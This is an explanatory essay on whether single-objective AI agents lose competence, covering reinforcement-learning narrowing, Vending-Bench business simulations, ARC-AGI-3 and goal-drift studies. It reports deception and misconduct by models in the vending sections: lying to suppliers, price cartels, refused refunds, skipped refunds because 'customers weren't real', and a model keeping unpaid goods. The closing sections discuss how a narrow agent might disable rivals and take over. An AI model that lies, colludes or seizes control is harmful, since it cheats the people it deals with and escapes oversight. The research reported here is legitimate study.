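pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k for larger *k*. Suppose a model solves each of two problems with probability 0.1. After training, it solves the first with probability 0.9 and never solves the second. Averaged over the two problems, its chances of success are:

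| Attempts | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.995 | 0.50 |

The training helps someone who can make only one attempt, but someone who can make seven attempts and check them all was better off with the old model.

### Where the old model catches up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared Qwen and Llama models with their *base models*, the versions before reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models did better with few attempts at each problem, but the base models generally overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 percentage points at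 128 attempts.

The loss grew as training went on. Yue and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The model's success rate nearly tripled on a single attempt but fell about 5 points at 256 attempts. On an easier set of problems, its success rate at 256 attempts was still slightly above its base model's after 150 training steps, but slightly below it by step 300.

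The trained models rarely solved problems that their base models had not. On AIME 2024, a hard American school competition with 30 problems, one base model solved 23 at least once. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

A model given many attempts may also guess the correct answer, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. On one set of 25 school problems, the base model reasoned soundly at least once on 24, and the trained model on 23. Guessing is even less likely to explain the programming results, because a random program almost never passes all its tests.

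Making the trained model's output more random did not restore what it had lost. *Distillation*, which trains a model on the written reasoning of a stronger one, did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

### Why rare right answers disappear

The reward gives no credit for variety, but it doesn't penalise rare correct answers either. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, points out that ideal training, with access to every possible answer, would make a correct answer more likely however rare it was. Real training uses small samples, which often miss rare answers. A model that solves a problem in 1 per cent of attempts has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. But if training samples eight attempts at a time, about 92 per cent of those groups will contain no correct answer, and the model learns nothing from them.

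That explains why such problems fail to improve, but not why they get worse. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, traced the decline to what they call *negative interference*. A model uses the same parameters for every problem, so learning to solve one can make it worse at another. To a first approximation, training on one answer changes the log-probability of a second answer by

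learning rate × similarity × advantage

The similarity between two answers is positive if the same parameter changes make both more likely, and negative if they make one more likely and the other less. As training continued, the model became steadily less likely to write correct solutions that the base model had written. The problems those solutions answered then supplied even fewer successes to learn from, and problems the model already solved easily came to dominate its training.

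Qwen's mathematical models, for example, can reason by writing code or in ordinary language. Ordinary language worked better at first on the training problems, so the model gradually stopped using code. On the Minerva benchmark, code had been more accurate. The share of Minerva problems the 7-billion-parameter model solved in one attempt still rose from 11.6 to 29.4 per cent, but the share it solved within 256 attempts fell from 66.9 to 60.7 per cent. Nguyen and colleagues tested three models on four sets of problems, and the base model outperformed the trained one at the largest number of attempts in 10 of the 12 comparisons.

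Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, found a similar loss on the training problems themselves. They counted how many problems a Llama model and a Qwen model had each solved at least once so far during training, and compared this with how many the unchanged base model solved when sampled the same number of times. The models in training were ahead at first but eventually fell behind. This should not have happened if each problem affected only its own answers, because an unsolved problem provides no signal for changing them. But the models also tried fewer different answers to problems they had never solved, because the loss of variety on solved problems had spread to unsolved ones.

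Some loss may be unavoidable. In *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, Liu (2026) treats a model as a mixture of strategies whose shares add up to 1, so using one strategy more often means using another less. If each strategy is the only way to solve some of the problems, any change that raises average pass@1 must make at least one problem less likely to be solved. But if one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, the model can switch to it and lose nothing. The proof assumes a fixed list of strategies, so it doesn't rule out training that creates a new one.

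The narrowing hurts the model's performance even when measured by the reward it was trained on. In the two-problem example, pass@1 could have reached 0.9 instead of 0.45 if training had strengthened the rare solution to the second problem. Yue and colleagues tried six training algorithms, and all of them left pass@1 on the test problems more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. That gap represents a lot of missed reward, though nobody knows how much of it better training could close. March's simulated organisation similarly lost correct beliefs when the members who held them conformed before the organisation could learn from those members.

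### Evidence that training can add skills

*ProRL* (2025), however, reported that prolonged training let models solve some problems that their base models could not solve even with extensive sampling. According to Nguyen and colleagues, *ProRL* attributed the narrowing in other experiments to training that was too short and to base models that were already too specialised.

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, tested a later version, ProRL v2, and 19 other released models, all trained from models that already reasoned at length. Yang split each change in pass@1 into three parts: finishing more answers within the length limit, getting a larger share of finished answers right, and solving problems that the starting model had got wrong in all eight attempts. At the length limit used in its training, ProRL v2's whole gain on physics problems came from finishing more answers. Across the 20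 models, newly solved problems added at most 2.1 points on any of four sets of physics and maths problems. Yang checked 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved and confirmed only 3.5 per cent of these apparent breakthroughs.

Yang also found little narrowing. The trained models solved 83 per cent of the physics problems that their starting models could solve, and the starting models solved 85 per cent of the problems that the trained models could solve. But eight attempts are too few to test *ProRL*'s claim about extensive sampling, or to reveal losses that appear only after hundreds of attempts.

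Other evidence suggests that training mostly makes models more reliable at finding solutions they could already find. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school maths problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) cites work in which favouring the base model's more probable answers, without reinforcement learning, matched or beat the trained model.

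The clearest evidence of a new skill comes from *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026). Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe pre-trained a small model from scratch on an invented system of symbols, so they knew exactly what it had seen. It learned single steps, such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". They then rewarded it only for reaching the right final symbol, and made the harder problems too long to solve one step at a time within the space allowed. The model discovered valid shortcuts, such as replacing "bae" with "a" in one step. At the two hardest levels, the base model never succeeded in 1,024 attempts, but the trained model could succeed within 16.

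They got a similar result when they trained Qwen3-4B, an existing language model, to simplify logic circuits. With 16 attempts at each problem, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 problems at each of four levels of difficulty. Before this training, the model rarely solved any of them, even with 1,024 attempts at each. The trained model also used a shortcut that its training had never required, and applied it correctly in 7 out of 9 circuits.

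The base models could already do the single steps and might have solved these problems if allowed to write more. But the shortcuts do seem to have been new, so rewarding right answers can build a skill out of simpler ones. Pre-training still matters. In the symbol experiment, shortcuts appeared reliably only if pre-training had included enough chains of simplifying steps, not just the same steps in isolation.

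*KARL* (2026) reports that training improved an information-searching agent's results at every number of attempts. After three rounds of training, the agent's best result from two attempts beat the base model's best from sixteen.

These findings are easier to reconcile if the effect of training depends on the task. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL* (2025) found real gains at 128 attempts only when pre-training had not covered the task heavily and the training problems lay at the edge of what the model could do. Pre-training often covers the tasks in standard maths and coding tests heavily, which would explain why Yue and colleagues saw no expansion. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) likewise suggests that the effect may depend on the model's state before training. One possible factor is whether the model already has the separate skills that a solution needs, even if it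 can't yet combine them reliably.

### What the remedies recover

Song and colleagues tried to preserve variety by rewarding exploration. They gave a bonus for answers that the model had rarely produced before:

bonus = 1 / √(number of times the model has given this answer)

This helped the model solve more of the training problems but did not consistently help on new ones. It worked better when Song and colleagues subtracted a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, an answer earns a bonus until the model has given it four times, and a penalty after that. Another version penalised repeated answers within a group, which raised the average number of different answers in a group of eight from 4.8 to 5.4 on unsolved problems. Both versions generally beat ordinary training on new problems. But the comparison covered only up to 32 attempts, so it doesn't show that the models recovered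 everything the base models could do.

Another remedy is to stop training on problems the model already does well on. Nguyen and colleagues trained only on problems where the model's most likely answer was wrong, and added a penalty for forgetting what the base model would have written. At the largest number of attempts, this beat ordinary training in all 12 comparisons and the base model in 9. Single-attempt scores fell by at most about 2 points, and some rose. Zhou instead kept the model close to its base version on problems where eight trial answers had all failed. Compared with ordinary training, this improved success both on a single attempt and over many attempts.

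Neither method supplies a solution that the base model could never find. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) supplied a small number of them. In each of three rounds, they identified problems that a model could not solve in 256 attempts, or could solve only after many. They gave it worked solutions to 20 of these, then resumed reinforcement learning. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary training lowered it by 0.5.

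The models failed on 538 test problems before this training and 350 afterwards. They solved 226 of the original 538 but failed on 38 that they could solve before. The worked solutions brought in outside knowledge, so these results do not show what the narrow reward can do alone. They do suggest that a model needs only a little help to start earning a reward it could not previously reach.

### What the loss means in practice

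In 2026, language models trained partly on checkable answers solved open problems in mathematics. This training therefore does not confine them to routine work, though it may limit them in other ways.

One reason may be that making known steps more reliable can greatly increase success on long tasks. Suppose a proof needs 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the proof about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success on each step to 90 per cent, it will complete the proof about once in eight attempts, without having learned any new step. Yang's results are consistent with this. In 26 cases, readers identified the step that made the difference between a trained model's right answer and its starting model's wrong one. In all 26, the starting model had written that step in other attempts, and in 17 it had written the step in its wrong answers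 but failed to follow it through.

The loss of variety matters most to people who can make many attempts and check them easily, such as a mathematician with an automatic proof checker. It matters less to someone asking a chatbot for medical advice, who couldn't tell which of 256 answers was correct.

Even the mathematician can recover some of the loss by keeping the base model and splitting attempts between it and the trained model. In the two-problem example, ten attempts succeed 65 per cent of the time on average with the base model and 50 per cent with the trained model. Five attempts with each succeed about 70 per cent of the time, because the trained model almost always solves the first problem and the base model sometimes solves the second.

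Most of these experiments used models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the strongest systems. But size alone may not solve the problem, since Nguyen and colleagues found that larger models tended to lose more.

### Reward and goal

A model can become narrower in this way without having a narrow goal. When the Qwen model stopped writing code, it need not have wanted a high score or had anything against code. Training had made one habit more likely and another less likely. (Whether such training can also teach a model to seek reward is a separate matter.)

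An agent whose only goal was to solve problems would have a reason to keep a method that rarely worked, since it might be the only one that could solve the next problem. The paperclip agent tries machine B for the same reason. But GRPO reinforces whatever did better than average in the latest group of answers, without accounting for what might be useful later, so it can discard a method that a planner with the same narrow aim would have kept.

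## How AI agents given one objective perform over long tasks

If having a single objective makes an AI agent less competent, long tasks such as running a business are a good place to look for evidence. Running a business takes thousands of decisions that affect one another, and mistakes may take weeks to discover, whereas a maths problem needs only one answer, which can be checked at once.

### A year with a vending machine

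In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a language model manages a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for a year, starting with $500. It looks for suppliers online, haggles with them by email, restocks the machine, sets prices and answers complaints. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. Some suppliers overcharge or swap one product for another, and reliable ones can go out of business. The model pays $2 a day for the site, and the run ends early if it fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

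Each model has instructions to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance, with nothing except the final balance counting. This narrow objective stays fixed for the whole year, but it isn't necessarily the model's only goal. Developers also train these models to be honest and helpful, and some turn down profitable frauds. The results therefore describe agents that have the same orders but follow them with different degrees of single-mindedness.

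Agents given the same orders can earn very different amounts. xAI's Grok 4.3 finished with $35, less than it started with, while its successor, Grok 4.7, finished with $10,537. The objective alone can't have held the earlier model back, though a narrow objective might still harm a weak agent more than a strong one.

The best models tend to keep using their tools at a steady rate all year, and they get good prices by negotiating or changing suppliers. They still earn much less than they could. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, roughly four times the highest average balance on the September 2026 leaderboard.

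### Honesty and earnings

The table lists the models in rough order of release, with their average balances over five or six runs of the single-player version. The Claude models come from Anthropic and the GPT models from OpenAI. The last column also covers conduct in a competitive version of the game.

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct that Andon Labs reported |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Lied about refunds, formed price cartels |
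| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Much the same |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted true prices, never joined a cartel |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Far below Opus 4.7 | Some price-fixing, no deception found |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented quotes, joined cartels, ignored refunds |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
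| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected cartels |

In May 2026, Opus 4.8 behaved much better than Opus 4.7 on Vending-Bench but earned much less. Its scruples seemed to be the reason, but Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes mistakes that have little to do with scruples. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It also often left its machine mostly empty.

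Anthropic had itself found that Opus 4.8 coped badly with agents trying to exploit it, a related weakness described in the document it published about the model. In a post listed on Backlist, Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs points out that this helps explain the poor result. This rival explanation for the low earnings would apply whatever the model's goals were.

Honesty may have cost Opus 4.8 something in negotiations, where Opus 4.7 got suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. Lying does sometimes work in this simulation. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a run in which Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for each soda and had asked its supplier for $1.00 without success. It then told a second supplier that it was already paying $1.00. The second supplier matched the invented price, which cut the cost of each can by about a quarter.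 (Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up.)

It is also unclear whether Opus 4.8 had any goal besides making money. When it turned down a cartel, its reasoning was mostly about the risk of punishment, and in one case it called collusion "risky and probably against the rules". An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had refused because it judged that integrity mattered more than short-term gains. Opus 4.8 might have been just a more cautious maximiser, so its low earnings are weak evidence of how much having more than one goal reduces earnings.

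Opus 5 set a record in July with $11,182, only $245 more than Opus 4.7 had made. Andon Labs gives a margin of $2,094 either way for Opus 5 and $1,181 for Opus 4.7, so the lead means little. Opus 5.5 made $1,947 less than Opus 5, and that gap means little too. Opus 5.5 considered joining price cartels about thirty times and always decided against it, but this can't explain its lower score, because the scores come from the single-player version, which has no rival machines to form a cartel with.

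GPT-6 Astra then beat all of them without lying, while GPT-6 Sol lied and came close to Astra's result. These models differ in how well they plan, remember and negotiate, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of single-mindedness. A better experiment would run one model many times with the usual instructions and many times with instructions that also gave weight to honest dealing, then compare the balances. Instructions about conduct do seem to affect behaviour. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) mentions a test of AI managers in which an explicit ban on coercion reduced the worst behaviour in every model, but it gives no figure for how the ban affected their performance.

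### Competing for the same customers

In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location, and customers nearly always choose the cheapest drinks. The agents can email each other, trade and make agreements, but each gets its own score. Reports sometimes confuse Arena with the version in which a model runs its business alone. TechRepublic, for instance, presents the $11,182 that Opus 5 made alone as the result of a competition. Opus 5 made about $7,000 in the Arena round that July, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site.

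| Round | Model | Balance alone | Balance in the Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | About $7,400 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | About $7,000 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |
| September 2026 | Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |

(A third model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, made about $3,200 in the July round.)

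Opus 5 did better than GPT-5.6 Sol when each ran alone and slightly worse when they competed. In April, Opus 4.7 similarly made about $3,400 more than GPT-5.5 in the single-player version but lost to it in the Arena. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said GPT-5.5 had won with clean tactics while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. Altman was praising his own company's product, but Andon Labs' reports support his account of GPT-5.5's conduct.

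The reversal may have happened because rivals can respond to bad behaviour, whereas a simulated customer who is denied a refund can do very little. Opus 5 broke 11 truces in the July games, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3, and a rival can respond to a broken truce by cutting its prices the next day. But GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol may just have been better at price wars.

Opus 5 finished the July round about $400 behind GPT-5.6 Sol despite refusing refunds. Over six games, it paid $8.54 in refunds, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655. If both models received similar complaints, Opus 5 saved about $108 a game by ignoring its own.

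Starting cartels didn't help Claude Fable 5 much. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that it was the only model to propose price-fixing in five Arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and that it came last. In a separate set of business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. GPT-6 Sol, however, lied to suppliers and won three of the four games in September. Dishonest agents have both won and lost in the Arena, and it is hard to conclude more from so few games.

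The simulation also leaves out most of the penalties for dishonesty. Agents can report a rival's conduct to the management, but they get an automatic reply and nobody acts on the report. In a real market, companies that fix prices risk fines and their managers can go to prison. Customers can dispute a card payment, and suppliers can check a suspicious quote or warn each other. A capable agent that cared only about money would have to take these risks into account, and might behave much better as a result. So neither bad conduct nor high earnings in the Arena can show how well a single-minded agent would run a real business.

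The agents often identify their environment as a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned at one point that it could skip a refund because the customers weren't real. Yet it refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to elicit it, although the fraud would have harmed nobody either. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids misconduct that is easy to detect more than misconduct that does the most harm. Whatever the reason, the refusal shows that there are things the model won't do for a higher balance.

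### Ignoring complaints to save thought

Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School had 20 models run a simulated vending business for a year and told them to maximise profit. They did not tell the agents to act illegally or unethically, but did not forbid it either. The Harvard Gazette (2026) reports a broad pattern of misconduct, including unpaid refunds and agreements to fix prices. Soltes calls the misconduct deliberate because the agents' reasoning showed that they did it to raise profits.

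Some agents stopped considering refunds to save the cost of thinking about them. Opus 5 reached a similar conclusion in the Arena, where it saw no clear penalty for leaving refund emails unanswered. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, the agents in these simulations pay $100 for every million tokens (words or pieces of words) they write. An agent that writes 5,000 tokens about a complaint spends 50 cents before it refunds anything, and the complaint may be about a $2 drink.

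Ignoring a class of messages is a sensible short cut as long as they contain nothing important. Pollack's committed agents did well in Tileworld for much the same reason. But ten customers asking for refunds on the same brand of crisps may mean that a supplier has sent stale stock, and an agent that no longer reads complaints will reorder it. Here a narrow goal does lead towards rigid pursuit, because the agent stops reading complaints when they seem to have no effect on profit and then can't find out when they begin to have one.

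Ignoring complaints may not have made the agents poorer. If complaints have no consequences in the simulation, an agent that ignores them is right by its own standard. A narrow goal does lead agents to lose information, but measuring the effect on profit would take a simulation in which some complaints matter to profit and the agent doesn't know which.

### Real customers

Agents that run real businesses have so far had almost the opposite problem from fixation. Anthropic's Project Vend put AI agents in charge of vending machines in offices and newsrooms. OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025) reports that people talked the agent into giving away stock and making illegal offers, and that it lost more than $1,000. An agent fixated on profit might have refused to give away stock. The trials used 2025 models, and the people around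 the machines enjoyed testing what they could get away with.

In a later, harder test by Andon Labs, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google think up their own businesses and compete to make the most profit in the real world. By early December 2026, 15 of these businesses had made 12 sales and lost $2,742 in total. One, which sells funeral programmes at short notice, had lost $503. Most new firms spend money before they earn any, and human founders given the same few weeks might have done no better. If the agents are failing, they are failing to find customers, and the sales figures are no evidence that they care too much about profit.

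### Stuck on a wrong idea

Agents with one objective can fail because they cling to a bad plan or lose track of what they were doing. Opus 4.8 clung to a bad plan in the Arena, where it priced a can of Coke well above its competitors' price. When sales stopped, it refused to lower the price and wrote about "premium positioning". Given its goal of making money, it should have tried a lower price, but it didn't revise its theory about its customers when they stayed away.

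The ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests of reasoning, looked for such errors more systematically. Its ARC-AGI-3 test has 135 small, handmade games. Players get no instructions, so they must work out the controls, rules and aim by experiment. At least two people without special training have solved each game. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation examined 160 replays of the two models. It wrote down a correct strategy for each public game, had AI coding tools compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand.

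Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a wrong theory and act on it confidently. In one game it cleared the first level in 37 actions while believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required it to match shapes and push them, but it kept clicking each target and never recovered. Its wrong theory had been good enough for the easy first level, much as the familiar checkmate satisfied the chess players who overlooked a shorter one. In another game it had found the right way to rotate and place a shape by step 23, but by step 60 it was pursuing a meaningless sign of progress.

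GPT-5.5 had the reverse trouble. It considered more ideas and was more likely to mention the correct one, but it didn't stick with it. In a game about mirrored movement it noticed the mirroring, then went on wondering whether it was playing Tetris, Frogger, Pong or the Tower of Hanoi. (GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the standard test, so the foundation used a special run that prompted it to describe its thinking, which may have changed how it played.)

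GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent on the test and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 per cent. Both scores are too close to zero to show whether stubbornness or indecision is worse. But the two models had the same aim and failed in opposite ways, so the aim can't be what makes an agent stubborn.

Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 (2025) describes an agent, built by an independent developer, that used the model to play the original Pokémon games from the 1990s. The software kept a written summary of the agent's situation and goals, which the agent reread at every step. If a false statement got into the summary, the agent treated it as true, and Google's researchers found that it could become fixated on impossible or irrelevant goals as a result. In one case, it searched for a cup of tea to give to a thirsty guard. The tea exists only in later remakes of the game, and in the original the guard accepts a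 drink from a vending machine.

The agent's final goal, to finish the game, was reasonable, and the agent never abandoned it. Its first full run took 813 hours, and a later run with better supporting software took about half as long. Finding the tea was an instrumental goal based on a false belief. An agent with ten other final goals would have read the same summary and looked for the tea too.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 have since risen quickly. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent in the summer of 2026, when the next-best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had 7.8 per cent. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software. Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game requires dropping theories that don't work, so the newer models must be better at this. That fits the view that fixation, at least on a theory, matters less as agents become more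 capable.

### Losing the thread

Astra's score also depended on its memory. The programmer Simon Willison notes that the score rose from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent with OpenAI software that kept the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations. The model and the games were the same. The cost of the test fell from $26,000 to $19,000.

Memory loss may also explain part of Opus 4.8's bad year. When a conversation grows too long for a model to hold, the software replaces the older parts with a summary, which loses details. At the highest reasoning setting, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as many reasoning tokens as it did one setting lower, the software condensed its history more than twice as often, and it earned much less. The model also rewrote the same strategy document about a hundred times per run and kept a dozen overlapping notes, including two whose names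 differed only in capitalization. Andon Labs offers memory loss as a hypothesis, but reducing Fable 5's reasoning in the same way did not help.

The Decoder reported that some runs of the first version of Vending-Bench, from 2025, spiralled into conspiracy theories, and that the researchers concluded AI systems still lacked long-term coherence. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided that its business had failed and tried to close it. When the simulation kept charging the $2 daily fee, the model reported this to the FBI as a cybercrime. The researchers found no clear link between such breakdowns and the model's memory filling up, so forgetting can't fully explain them. In this run, rigidity led the agent to lose sight of making money, because it held on to the mistaken belief that the business had closed and interpreted every later charge in light of it.

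Hägele and colleagues use a measure called incoherence to separate consistent errors from scattered ones over many runs. Suppose the best price for a can is $2. An agent that charges $2.50 in every run looks stuck. It is off by 50 cents each time, and its incoherence is 0. An agent that can't settle might charge $1.50 in half its runs and $2.50 in the other half. It is also off by 50 cents each time, but its average price is exactly right, so all its error is variance and its incoherence is 1.

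In tests of language models, incoherence rose when a model happened to think for longer than usual. Deliberately giving a model a larger reasoning budget reduced incoherence slightly, but by less than the spontaneous longer thinking raised it. Larger models were more coherent on easy tasks but not reliably so on hard ones. In a simpler experiment, networks of different sizes were trained to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curve. As the networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that they improved more quickly at identifying the goal than at pursuing it consistently.

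Asking a model the same question many times and combining its answers averages out the random variation between them. This is little help to an agent in the middle of a task, because it can't place the same stock order several times and average the results.

An agent can also act coherently while drifting away from its original goal, which researchers call *goal drift*. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured this in a simulated investment firm, where an agent traded shares with one assigned goal and then faced pressure to pursue a competing one. The best agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra supporting software, followed its instructions almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but all the models drifted to some degree. Drift was associated with a growing tendency to continue patterns in the record of past actions.

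The Gemini agent playing Pokémon also tended to repeat old actions instead of making new plans once its history had grown well past 100,000 tokens. This repetition looks like stubbornness if the situation has changed and like drift if the goal has changed, but it can happen without the agent being committed to anything.

Newer models keep to their instructions better. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI admits that its earlier models sometimes mistook a user's correction for a new goal and forgot the original request or its limits, and it presents Astra as an improvement. Early testers at the technology newsletter Latent.Space agree. In their own *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), they describe the model staying coherent over billions of tokens in a single thread, thousands of times longer than the trading experiment.

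Menon and colleagues (2026) repeated that experiment with models from the generation before Astra, and most of them resisted direct pressure well. The researchers then had each model continue from the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted from its goal. Many of the models drifted too, even though their instructions still contained the right goal, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. This could matter for companies that let one agent take over another's unfinished work, because the second agent may continue the first one's mistakes even if it would not have made them itself.

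## Whether training and competition weed out narrow goals

Even if an agent with a narrow goal is possible, it may lose to rivals with other goals. Training might also remove narrow goals before an AI system is released, because it strengthens whichever habits earn the most reward.

### The burden of wanting only paperclips

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, argues that competition works against narrow goals. It disputes that we should expect an AI to keep a simple goal it picked up in training while it improves itself. It accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible and that intelligence doesn't make a mind kind.

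Keeping the paperclip goal would take the AI extra work. As it learned more physics, it would have to keep translating "paperclip" into its new concepts, a difficulty also described in Taylor's obliqueness thesis. It would have to keep wanting paperclips after learning that it wants them only because of an accident in training. It would also have to reject changes to itself that would make its motives more adaptable. Some of its rivals might value intelligence and power for their own sake. They would have no concept like "paperclip" to keep translating and could put all their effort into winning.

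The essay draws on the philosopher Nick Land, who thinks selection favours agents that pursue instrumental goals, such as survival, resources and greater ability, until agents want these things for their own sake. The author therefore expects the eventual winners to value intelligence above all, but sees in this no reason to expect a good outcome for humans.

The argument's main evidence is human history. Evolution gave people an urge to explore the next valley, and they have since mapped the faint radiation left over from the early universe. This suggests that goals can broaden as minds develop. But people started with many drives, and the example doesn't show that those who kept the old goals lost to those who acquired new ones.

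Even a small burden could matter if growth compounds. Suppose two machines start with equal resources and reinvest everything they earn. One values capability itself and grows by 10 per cent a year. The other aims to make paperclips, and its extra work holds its growth to 9.5 per cent. After 100 years, the paperclip machine has about 39 per cent of their combined resources, and after 1,000 years about 1 per cent. Arbital answers that a competent agent could do the extra work, but this is less reassuring when the agent competes with a rival that doesn't have to do it.

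The author lists five observations that would count against the argument:

- Increasingly capable models keep their literal training targets through major changes in how they understand the world.
- Systems that modify themselves protect whatever goals they inherited, without drifting towards keeping more options open.
- Agents that optimise for intelligence routinely lose to agents with rigid, narrow targets in complex environments.
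- Reflection does not tend to unsettle parochial goals, in people or in AI systems.
- A single system locks in a narrow goal before competition can affect it.

The last of these would make the argument less comforting but not false, since the author thinks it could still hold in the long run. The third is the easiest to test, but the Arena games were too short and too few to settle it, and dishonest agents both won and lost in them.

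### Paperclips later

The usual reply, which follows from instrumental convergence, is that a paperclip machine can build up its abilities first and make paperclips once it is safe. The essay accepts this but argues that the plan would probably not survive long reflection and repeated changes in the machine's concepts.

That doubt seems overstated. A machine that puts off making paperclips hardly needs the concept of a paperclip in the meantime, so the effort of maintaining it may stay roughly constant while the machine's resources grow. A rival that values intelligence must also translate its goal as its concepts change, because it has to decide what counts as intelligence. And learning where a goal came from needn't weaken it, since people know that their love for their children is a product of evolution and don't love them any less.

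A more serious drawback of postponement is that, if the competition never ends, the machine may never reach the point where it is safe to make paperclips. It could survive indefinitely and still fail by its own standard. If it sets aside some steel for paperclips in the meantime, it grows more slowly than a rival that achieves its goal just by becoming more capable. Endless competition would therefore hurt any agent whose goal uses up resources, including one that wanted to build hospitals.

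### Ants, and winning once

A commenter on the essay objected that ants are very successful without much intelligence because they suit their surroundings so well. The commenter suggested that, similarly, small programs that copy themselves using almost no resources, change quickly and take in useful parts of one another might outcompete a few very clever agents. The author replied that ants aren't competing with humans to rule anything, and that if they were, humans could change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt.

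The reply explains why ants don't dominate the world, but not why they would disappear. Thinking uses energy, and an agent in a stable niche, like Bostrom's sea squirt, may do better by thinking less. Selection can therefore preserve simple agents with simple goals for a very long time, though such agents probably couldn't turn the Earth into paperclip factories.

A narrow agent might also need to win only once. It could gain a decisive lead, disable its rivals and then keep its goal unchallenged. The author calls this the strongest objection and answers that even a sole ruler has to keep thinking in order to repair itself, control its descendants and guard against threats it can't fully predict. The author also finds it contradictory for an agent to be reflective enough to conquer everyone but never notice that its goal is a leftover from training.

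The first answer shows that the ruler has to stay intelligent, which it could do for the sake of its paperclips. Nothing in it requires the ruler to change its goal. The need to control descendants is more of a threat, because copies that drifted slightly towards wanting power might spread at the expense of loyal ones. The second answer assumes that an agent that noticed the origin of its goal would care about it. (The author also thinks most of the near-term danger comes from powerful but brittle systems that do their damage before any of this selection takes effect.)

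### When others can see the goal

A narrow goal can also handicap an agent because of how others respond to it. Bostrom noted that the agent may then do better by rewriting its goal, and *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) develops the idea. Häggström has also defended the orthogonality thesis against Müller and Cannon.

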